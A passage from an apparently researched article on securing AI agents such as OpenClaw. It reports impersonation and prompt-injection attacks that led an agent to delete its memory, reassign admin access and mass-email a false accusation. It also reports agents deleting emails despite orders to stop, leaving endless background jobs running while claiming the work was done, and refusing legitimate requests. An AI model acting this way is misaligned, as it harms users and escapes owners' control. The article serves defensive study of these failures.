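The attacker then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. On the attacker's orders, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

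After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same disguise to invent an emergency, telling Ash that a named person was trying to harm Chris and all Jews and that it should warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its entire contact list, and within minutes several recipients were asking about the message. If the accused had been a real person, the emails could have seriously damaged their reputation.

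Removing Ash's Discord account would have prevented both attacks, because both sets of orders came through it. Removing only its email account would have stopped the mass mailing but not the deletion of its files. Shapira and colleagues suggest the less drastic measure of putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions. This would help only on Discord, and the agent would still have to check the ID correctly every time.

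### Why the model has to guess who is asking

A later study, *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), found that OpenClaw checks whether a sender may reach the agent and reserves some tools for the owner. The model then gets the text of the message without a stable ID for the sender or a list of what that person may do. (The version that Ash ran on evidently did show it Discord IDs.) OpenClaw's security policy assumes "one trusted operator", so the omission is deliberate, and it suits a personal assistant better than an agent shared by a team.

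Siu and colleagues tested ten models on 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contained the same request, but the agent should carry it out in one and refuse in the other. For example, the agent might read a memo containing a request to email a client's contact list to someone. It should send the list if a verified colleague wrote the memo, but not if an unverified outsider did.

Without information about authority, the models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs. They got both right in only 5.8%, and only by chance, because the two scenarios looked identical. When the researchers labelled the source of each text and listed what the user was allowed to do, the models got both right in 49% of pairs.

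The models also refused or failed to complete 37% of the requests they should have carried out, even with this information. Software that blocked every unauthorised action would have raised the share of fully correct pairs to only 63%, because it can't make a model carry out a request it has wrongly declined. An agent that takes requests from several people is therefore likely to frustrate some of the people it is meant to serve, even if its owner blocks every unauthorised action.

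### Tasks that never ended

In another *Agents of Chaos* experiment, a researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to reply to each other's Discord messages. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They could not have had this conversation without their chat accounts.

The researcher also asked Ash to keep checking whether a file was up to date. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition, then reported that the setup was complete. Removing Ash's chat account would not have prevented this mistake, because the programs ran in the shell. The owner could have caused the same problem by making the request through OpenClaw's web page.

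### Attacks that the agents resisted

The agents also refused some fairly elaborate attacks. One researcher tried to get an agent to post a message that would instruct other agents to send out their IDs and spread a false warning. The researcher disguised the instructions as encoded text, put them in a picture and surrounded requests with fake administrator tags. The agent recognised and refused the attacks, including more than 14 variations of the fake tags. Without messaging accounts, it could not have spread the message through them even if it had obeyed.

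Another researcher asked an agent to send an email with a forged sender address, presenting this as a test of its skill. The agent refused, and kept refusing when the researcher insisted the exercise was harmless. If it had agreed, removing its email account might have made little difference, because a program run from a shell can also try to send forged mail.

Jarvis had given away Danny's emails, but it refused to edit them directly in storage. The attacker claimed that a bank account number in one message was wrong and pointed out that Jarvis shared storage with the email software. Without a chat account, Jarvis would not have received this request, but it would still have had the access needed to tamper with the mail.

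The last example is a weaker success than it looks. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rejected the warning, then asked the Discord account to confirm that it had not been stolen. A thief would have confirmed this too, so if the warning had been true, the agents would have kept obeying the thief and ignoring their real owner. If that Discord account had been their only link to the owner, no warning, true or false, could have reached them by email.

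*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often attacks succeed. It tested four automated attack services against ten open-source agent applications in 46 scenarios. In one scenario, an ordinary member of a group chat tries to make an office assistant reveal client information from its private conversation with an administrator. The services succeeded 21.0% to 25.4% of the time, and at least one succeeded in 18 of the scenarios. The other 28 were not necessarily safe, since the attacks may have failed because they were poor.

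### Flaws in OpenClaw's chat connections

The attacker who posed as Chris fooled the model. In some of OpenClaw's chat connections, an attacker could also use a false name to get past the program that controls who may talk to the model.

OpenClaw has a separate piece of software, called an adapter, for each chat service. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, examined 35 advisories, or published notices of security flaws, that affected these adapters on 15 platforms:

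- 13 concerned checks on who had sent a message.
- 10 concerned webhook authentication. A webhook is a web address where a chat service delivers new messages. Some adapters did not properly verify that a delivery came from the service, so an attacker could submit a forged one.
- 12 concerned leaked credentials or injected content. For example, the Telegram adapter wrote its access token to a log, and the Slack adapter passed unfiltered event data to the agent.

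Suppose the owner of an agent on Nextcloud Talk, a chat service for organisations, allows messages only from "alice", meaning the account whose permanent ID is alice. The adapter also accepted messages from anyone whose display name was alice, and any user could change their display name. A stranger could therefore get past the sender check without stealing a password or finding a technical flaw in Nextcloud.

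Telegram usernames caused a similar problem because people can give them up. If Alice released @alice, the next person to claim it would inherit her access to the agent. OpenClaw's developers had written a test to confirm that Telegram usernames worked for granting access. They later reversed the test to confirm that the adapter rejects usernames, and added a tool that replaces those in old settings with permanent numeric IDs.

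Suwansathit and colleagues blame the way developers built the adapters. Each adapter had its own code for identifying senders, so developers repeated the same mistake across platforms. A single shared check could have prevented all 13 flaws of the first type.

The figure of 35 dates from February 2026. By 15 April, the number of advisories about chat connections had risen to 119, out of 470 for all of OpenClaw. More researchers were examining the software by then, so the increase doesn't show that the code was getting worse.

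An owner who connects the agent to only one chat service avoids the flaws in the other adapters. Using only OpenClaw's web page avoids the flaws in every adapter, but the owner still depends on the gateway, and 121 of the 470 advisories concerned the gateway's own connections.

### More than 500 unwanted iMessages

An agent with a messaging account can also cause trouble without being attacked. At the end of January 2026, software engineer Chris Boyd set up OpenClaw to email a news digest every morning at 5.30. He then gave it access to iMessage, and it began sending unwanted messages.

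An OpenClaw agent malfunctioned and sent more than 500 messages to its user, Boyd, and his wife, by Boyd's own count. That figure is from the full Bloomberg report, reprinted as The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). The headline of Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) rounds it to 500. The agent also messaged random contacts, but the report doesn't give a number for those, and Bloomberg doesn't explain what caused the malfunction.

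Boyd called OpenClaw dangerous and changed its code to reduce the risks. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that it was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks. But even a skilled user can't easily predict a fault like this, and Boyd's contacts hadn't chosen to use OpenClaw.

Without access to iMessage, the agent could not have sent any of these messages, and Boyd would still have got the morning digest by email. A separate account would have helped less. OpenClaw's *iMessage* explains how to give an agent its own Mac user and iMessage identity, which would keep it from seeing the owner's message history and perhaps contacts. But the agent could still flood anyone whose address it had with messages. A limit of 20 messages a day, enforced by the program that sends them, would have prevented the rest.

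### Three substitutes for full messaging access

An owner who needs an agent to send some messages can restrict it to one private channel, limit it to a fixed list of recipients, or have it write drafts for a person to send. The table below gives estimates of how each restriction would have worked in three of the incidents above.

| Substitute | Jarvis gives away Danny's emails | Ash sends a false accusation | Boyd's agent sends 500 messages |
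|---|---|---|---|
| One private channel with the owner | Prevented | Prevented, if software checks the owner's permanent ID | Other people get none; Boyd could still get hundreds |
| Fixed list of recipients | Prevented, unless the attacker is on the list | Goes only to people on the list | Random contacts get none; Boyd and his wife probably still do |
| Drafts that a person sends | Prevented, if Danny reads the draft | Prevented, if Chris reads the draft | Prevented, though hundreds of drafts may pile up |

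#### One private channel with the owner

OpenClaw already has most of what this arrangement requires. Its *Access control and allowlists* explains that an unknown sender gets a code by default, and the agent ignores their messages until the owner approves the code. If the owner approves nobody else and the agent has no other way to send messages, the channel is private.

Strangers' text can still reach the agent through web pages, documents and emails. It can also come through the private channel, because when the owner replies to a message that quotes someone else, OpenClaw by default passes the quoted text to the model.

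Data can also leak through link previews. Many chat services fetch a linked page to create a preview, so private data hidden in the link's address can reach an attacker without anyone clicking. Willison (2024) described this risk and noted that apps posting to Slack can turn previews off. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* later reported that OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram.

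Previews therefore let data leave through a private channel. If an agent reads a calendar, a mailbox and a folder of files, and can send data only through this channel, it has three leak paths with previews on and none with them off.

The arrangement also gives less protection once the owner approves a second person. By default, OpenClaw puts everyone's direct messages in the same session, so the agent may have the owner's conversation in its context when it answers somebody else. Owners who share an agent can change a setting to keep these conversations separate.

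#### A fixed list of recipients

OpenClaw's pairing codes and allowlists control who can write to the agent. Limiting whom the agent can write to requires a separate check in the program that sends its messages. That check should identify recipients by permanent ID or full address. Otherwise, it could repeat the mistake with "alice".

A fixed list of approved recipients suits an agent with a narrow job, such as sending a weekly rota to the same six colleagues, but not one that answers enquiries from new customers. The list doesn't restrict what a message contains, so the agent could still send one colleague's medical details to the other five. If an attacker takes over the account of someone on the list, the agent can send the attacker private data through an approved address. Group chats need particular care because a new member can join after the owner has approved the group.

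#### Drafts that a person sends

For personal texts, OpenClaw recommends having the agent write drafts that the owner approves before they go out. This safeguard is much weaker if the agent can send messages itself and has only been instructed to wait.

Agents don't always obey an instruction to ask before acting. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* reports that in February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting them anyway and ignored orders to stop that Yue sent by phone, so Yue had to run to the computer. According to Yue, as reported in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), the inbox was too large for the model to process at once. OpenClaw summarised the earlier conversation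 to make room, and may have lost the instruction to wait. Read-only access would have protected the emails even if the instruction was lost.

Approval can fail even when the agent waits for it. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, tested a programming assistant that started work when a developer tagged a problem report. They hid instructions in the report, inside a link with no visible text. The developer saw an ordinary report and approved it, but the assistant also read the hidden instructions.

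The visible text of a link in a draft may not match its address, so the owner should see the full address and the exact recipients before approving the draft. If the draft appears in a chat app with link previews on, a malicious link can leak data before the owner decides whether to send the message.

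## Offering a risky tool only when the task needs it

A developer can keep a messaging tool off the agent's list of tools until a task calls for it, and remove it afterward. An assistant that normally can't send email could still send the one reply its user asks for, which it couldn't do if the tool were permanently excluded. Recipient lists and drafts, by contrast, restrict a tool the agent always has.

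Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose Risk-Aware Causal Gating, in which a program outside the model works out a new tool list before each step of a task. The model can call only the tools on the current list. If an agent has no sending tool while it reads an attacker's email, it can't send anything, however persuasive the email is.

Leaving every tool on the list and telling the model which ones are powerful is simpler and can help a lot, but the model can still ignore what it is told. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with eight models in 544 scenarios in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*. Each scenario offered ordinary tools that could do the job after failing once, and more powerful tools that the task didn't need. In the best case, labels and an instruction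 to use the least powerful tool raised the share of tasks completed without an overpowered tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

### How the program chooses tools

The program has a record for each tool. For `send_email`, the main entries would be:

- Preconditions: facts that must hold before the tool can work, here that a draft exists.
- Effects: facts that the tool makes true, here `email_sent`.
- Risk level: low, medium or high. Tools that only read are low, reversible changes such as moving a file are medium, and sending, deleting, sharing and paying are high.
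- Authorisation variables: facts showing that the action has permission, here `recipient_confirmed`.

The user's goal is also a fact, such as `email_sent`. At each step, the program finds the chain of tools with the lowest total weight that leads from the facts established so far to the goal, and it considers only the next tool in that chain. If that tool is medium or high risk, the program offers it only if the set of established facts *s* contains all the tool's authorisations *A* as well as all its preconditions *R* (*A* ⊆ *s* and *R* ⊆ *s*).

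A chain's score is its number of steps plus λ times its total risk penalty, and the program picks the chain with the lowest score. The penalty is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high, and the operator chooses λ. With λ = 2, a single high-risk step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, while three low-risk steps score 3, so the program picks the longer, safer chain.

If an authorisation is missing, the program offers a tool that can obtain it, such as one that asks the user to confirm the recipient. If no trusted tool can obtain it, the program offers no risky tool and asks for help.

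### Measuring exposure during an email summary

Iyer and Babu measure exposure in two main ways. The first is the number of medium- and high-risk tools the agent can see at a given step. The second is the sum of those tools' penalties, so a tool that transfers money counts four times as much as one that moves a calendar event.

Their test system has 100 tools, of which 26 are risky, and the penalties add up to 95. This implies 23 high-risk and 3 medium-risk tools, since 23 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 95. Suppose the user asks for a summary of Dana's email about the budget:

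| Step | Tool the task needs | Risky tools visible, no gate | Weighted count, no gate | Risky tools visible, gated | Weighted count, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_emails` | 26 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | `read_email` | 26 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | `summarize_email` | 26 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 78 | 285 | 0 | 0 |

The third step matters most, because by then the agent has read Dana's email and any instructions hidden in it. Without the gate, it could then send, delete or share things.

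Iyer and Babu's list of tools suggests that sending is authorised from the third step of this task, because reading an email also sets `recipient_confirmed`, although they describe sending as never authorised. Their system doesn't offer `send_email` only because a summary doesn't require it. Reading an email also sets `deletion_approved`, although few people would regard opening a message as agreeing to delete it. A real deployment should get both approvals from the user.

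If the user had asked for a reply to Dana, the sending tool would appear only at the fourth and last step, where it would add 1 to the count and 4 to the weighted count.

### Testing the gate

The benchmark, RiskGate, has 182 tasks involving calendars, email and files. In 80 of them, a risky tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. The researchers attacked each one with three versions of an injected instruction (a direct command, a role-play and an encoded text), which gave 240 trials per method.

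The first test replaced the model with a simple program that always follows an injected instruction if the tool is available to it. This is the worst case for a defence.

| Tools the agent sees | Risky tools per step | Weighted count per step | Unauthorised exposures per task | Injected calls that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 100% |
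| Ten that best match the request's words | 2.66 | 7.77 | 5.51 | 100% | 100% |
| All whose preconditions hold | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 75% | 100% |
| Next tool on the shortest path | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 25% | 100% |
| Full gate, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Full gate, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0 | 0% | 89% |

An unauthorised exposure occurs when the agent can see a risky tool at a step where that tool isn't authorised. Most of the reduction in these exposures comes from offering only the next tool on the shortest path. The authorisation check removes the rest, which occur in 20 tasks where a dangerous tool offers a shortcut to the goal. With λ = 0.5, the penalty was too small to make the program avoid the shortcut. The program then withheld the tool because it wasn't authorised, so those tasks failed.

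The researchers then ran the 80 tasks with seven hosted models: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B, Nova Premier, Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite. They compared only the shortest-path filter and the full gate. Every model made the injected call in 25% of trials with the filter and in none with the gate. With both methods, the models completed every task that needed a risky tool. The gate used about 17% more tokens than the filter, mainly because obtaining authorisation takes extra steps.

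It is suspicious that seven such different models all scored exactly 25%. Where the interface allowed it, the researchers forced the model to choose a tool, and the filter offered only the next tool on the path. The models may therefore have had no real chance to refuse. The result confirms that a model can't call a tool it doesn't have, but it is weak evidence of how often these models would obey an attacker.

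Iyer and Babu also wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks, and they call the lack of an outside benchmark their most important gap. Each task comes with its goal already written as a fact. In ordinary use, a request like "sort out my inbox" has to be turned into such a goal first, and a mistake in that step would give the agent the wrong tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to score such systems, and recommends counting wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

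### What happens when an attacker forges the approval

The gate checks whether `recipient_confirmed` is among the established facts, but it doesn't check how the fact got there. If an attacker sends an email containing the words "recipient confirmed" and a tool reads it and records those words as a fact, the attacker has approved their own request.

Iyer and Babu therefore require that only trusted sources, such as the user's confirmation or a system check, can record an authorisation. A tool that copies or summarises outside text must never record one. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) calls the same principle "No authority through data".

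The researchers ran 240 trials without this rule, letting the injected text set the authorisation itself. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 25%, the same as with the shortest-path filter alone. It rose no further because the dangerous tool wasn't the next step towards the goal in the other 60 tasks.

A genuine approval can also be too vague. The fact `recipient_confirmed` doesn't specify which recipient the user confirmed. If the user confirms Dana and the agent then addresses the email to someone else, the fact is still true and the sending tool is still available.

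### Misusing a tool the task really needs

The gate controls whether the agent may use a tool, but not how the agent uses it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem using a smart front door. The owner asked an agent to give a daughter access, using the ID in a recent message. The agent ran on CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. The agent made the right calls in the right order, first reading the message and then granting access, but text hidden in the message had replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's. Iyer and Babu's gate would have had the same weakness, because the task required the tool that grants access.

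In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether several defences would allow tool calls that a task didn't need. They used 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, Slack, travel and office work. Limiting the agent to exactly the tools each task required still allowed 35.5% of the unneeded calls, weighted by how much harm they could do, and left 99 of 609 attacks possible. In one task, the user wants to update a rent payment, and the attacker wants to redirect a different payment with the same tool.

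That list stayed the same for the whole task, so a gate that changes it at each step should do better. It still couldn't distinguish the rent payment from the attacker's payment when both use the tool the agent needs at that step.

The labels are also limited because each describes a single tool, and tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. By Iyer and Babu's criteria, a tool that reads email and one that opens web pages are both low risk, since neither changes anything. An agent with both would have a weighted count of 0, so the exposure measures would miss that it could leak emails through the web pages it opens.

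Tools with the same risk level can differ greatly in how much they allow. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied the permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, files and other services. Either of two permissions lets an agent list and create permission grants. One opens 355 parts of the interface and the other opens 11, but Microsoft gives both its highest risk level. About 30% of the Graph tasks Xu constructed had no single smallest set of permissions, because each option allowed something that another didn't.

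### Checking recipients and following the data

Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, checks the details of each call as well as the tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed, and the list says to post a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account:

1. A model writes the first rules from the user's request. They allow only a search for Alice's email.
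2. After the agent reads the list, the model proposes adding tools to read emails and post to Slack. This widens the agent's access, so it requires approval.
3. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name. This narrows the agent's access, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The rules don't allow sending email, and adding it would require another approval.

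A separate program that doesn't use a language model checks whether each change widens or narrows the rules, so an attacker who fools the model still can't widen the agent's access without approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests used GPT-4o, an older model that is easier to fool than the best current ones. Every change that widened the agent's permissions was approved automatically, as a careless user might do. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval. A simpler defence that selected whole tools before each task stopped fewer attacks, and the agent completed fewer tasks with it.

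In independent tests by Sharma and colleagues, Progent allowed 10.3% of unneeded calls by weight and left 34 attacks open, compared with 35.5% and 99 for the list of tools. Progent didn't reduce the number of tasks completed, but strict rules can. A system called AC4A allowed about as much unneeded access as Progent and cut task completion from 85.6% to 50.5%. Sharma and colleagues couldn't show that tighter rules stopped real attacks, because the AgentDojo attack they tried failed even against their undefended agent.

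Progent can't check clicks on a screen, so it doesn't suit agents that operate a phone by tapping.

Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, is better at catching dangerous combinations. It records which tools, agents and databases have passed information to one another during a request. One of its rules blocks the email tool if that tool has received information from a tool that reads highly sensitive personal data. This applies a point from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it.

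SEAgent stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, where 39.1% succeeded against an undefended agent. It wrongly blocked 5.1% of legitimate tasks that used three or more tools, and none of the simpler ones. In both wrongly blocked tasks, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which SEAgent treated as untrusted, before booking an appointment or recording health data. SEAgent allows anything that no rule covers, so a developer who adds a new way to send data must also add a rule for it. The email rule would presumably also stop a user from sending test results to their own doctor.

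Another approach is to split the work between two agents, so that the one with risky tools never reads outside text directly. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tried this on 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single OpenClaw agent. Two of them (0.31%) still worked. When the agent that read the outside text also had to pass on its findings in a fixed format, none did.

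### A photo on request

Suppose Iyer and Babu's gate controlled an old phone on the kitchen shelf, and the user asked whether the cat had eaten. The agent needs a photo, but nobody has approved one, so the gate first offers the agent a tool for asking the user's permission. The user agrees to one picture from the kitchen phone. The gate then adds the photo tool to the agent's list and removes it after the agent takes the picture.

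The gate would need two changes to work this way. First, the developer would have to label the photo tool high risk because of what it can reveal. The gate's risk levels mostly reflect what a tool changes or sends, so it might otherwise treat taking a photo as reading, give it a penalty of 0, and require no approval.

Second, approvals don't expire during a task. The program adds facts but never removes them, so `photo_approved` would remain true after the first picture. If the task seemed to need another picture, the program could offer the photo tool again without asking for approval. An approval should cover one picture from one camera and end when the agent has taken it. This would be much narrower than OpenClaw's opt-in, which allows photos until somebody deletes the entry.

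The picture may also contain printed instructions, so the agent shouldn't have a sending tool when it looks at it.

### A location on request

If the user asks for the nearest station, the agent can read the phone's location and search a map, or it can ask for a street name and search the map. With location labelled medium risk and λ = 2, the first option scores 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and the second scores 2. The program picks the lower score, so it would ask for the street name. This protects the user's exact position, but a street name is little help if the user is lost, so the user should be able to choose to share their location instead.

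Once the agent has read the location, removing the tool leaves the coordinates in the conversation. The agent could still include them in a later email or web request. A rule like SEAgent's could prevent this by tracking the data after the tool is removed.

An attacker might also wait until a user's request makes the risky tool available. Ji and colleagues give the example of a search result that tells an agent to grant location access at the next request, much as the calendar invitations made Gemini wait for the user to say thank you. SEAgent clears the agent's working memory after each request and restores only the entries that seem relevant to the next one. It also restores the record of where each entry came from, so its rules still apply.

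### When temporary access is enough

Temporary access suits a capability that the user needs only occasionally, if the request makes the need clear and one use can do only limited harm. The photo of the cat qualifies if the user is there to approve it and the phone points at a food bowl. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise recommends short-lived access for high-stakes work, with a person's approval where appropriate, and standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo.

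In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) compared standing limits with limits for each task, using 600 requests in a fictional company. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the access they would otherwise have had, weighted by risk. Adding a small model that chose permissions for each task raised this to 84.4%. But for 21% of the test requests, that model withheld something the task needed, and the agent would then have had to ask a person or give up.

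Frequent permission prompts weaken the protection because people stop reading them. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but a user in the habit of agreeing may also approve a harmful one.

If an agent has no real use for a capability, leaving it out permanently is safer than gating it, because a gate adds code that could have a bug. When an agent works overnight, nobody is awake to approve a photo. Gating the camera tool also protects little if the agent still has a shell or control of the whole desktop.

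Leaving the tool out entirely is also safer when the person who approves access isn't the one a mistake would harm, as when a user lets an agent read messages that friends wrote. Some mistakes are too serious to risk even once. If an agent leaked the location of someone hiding from a violent former partner, removing the agent's access afterwards would be too late.
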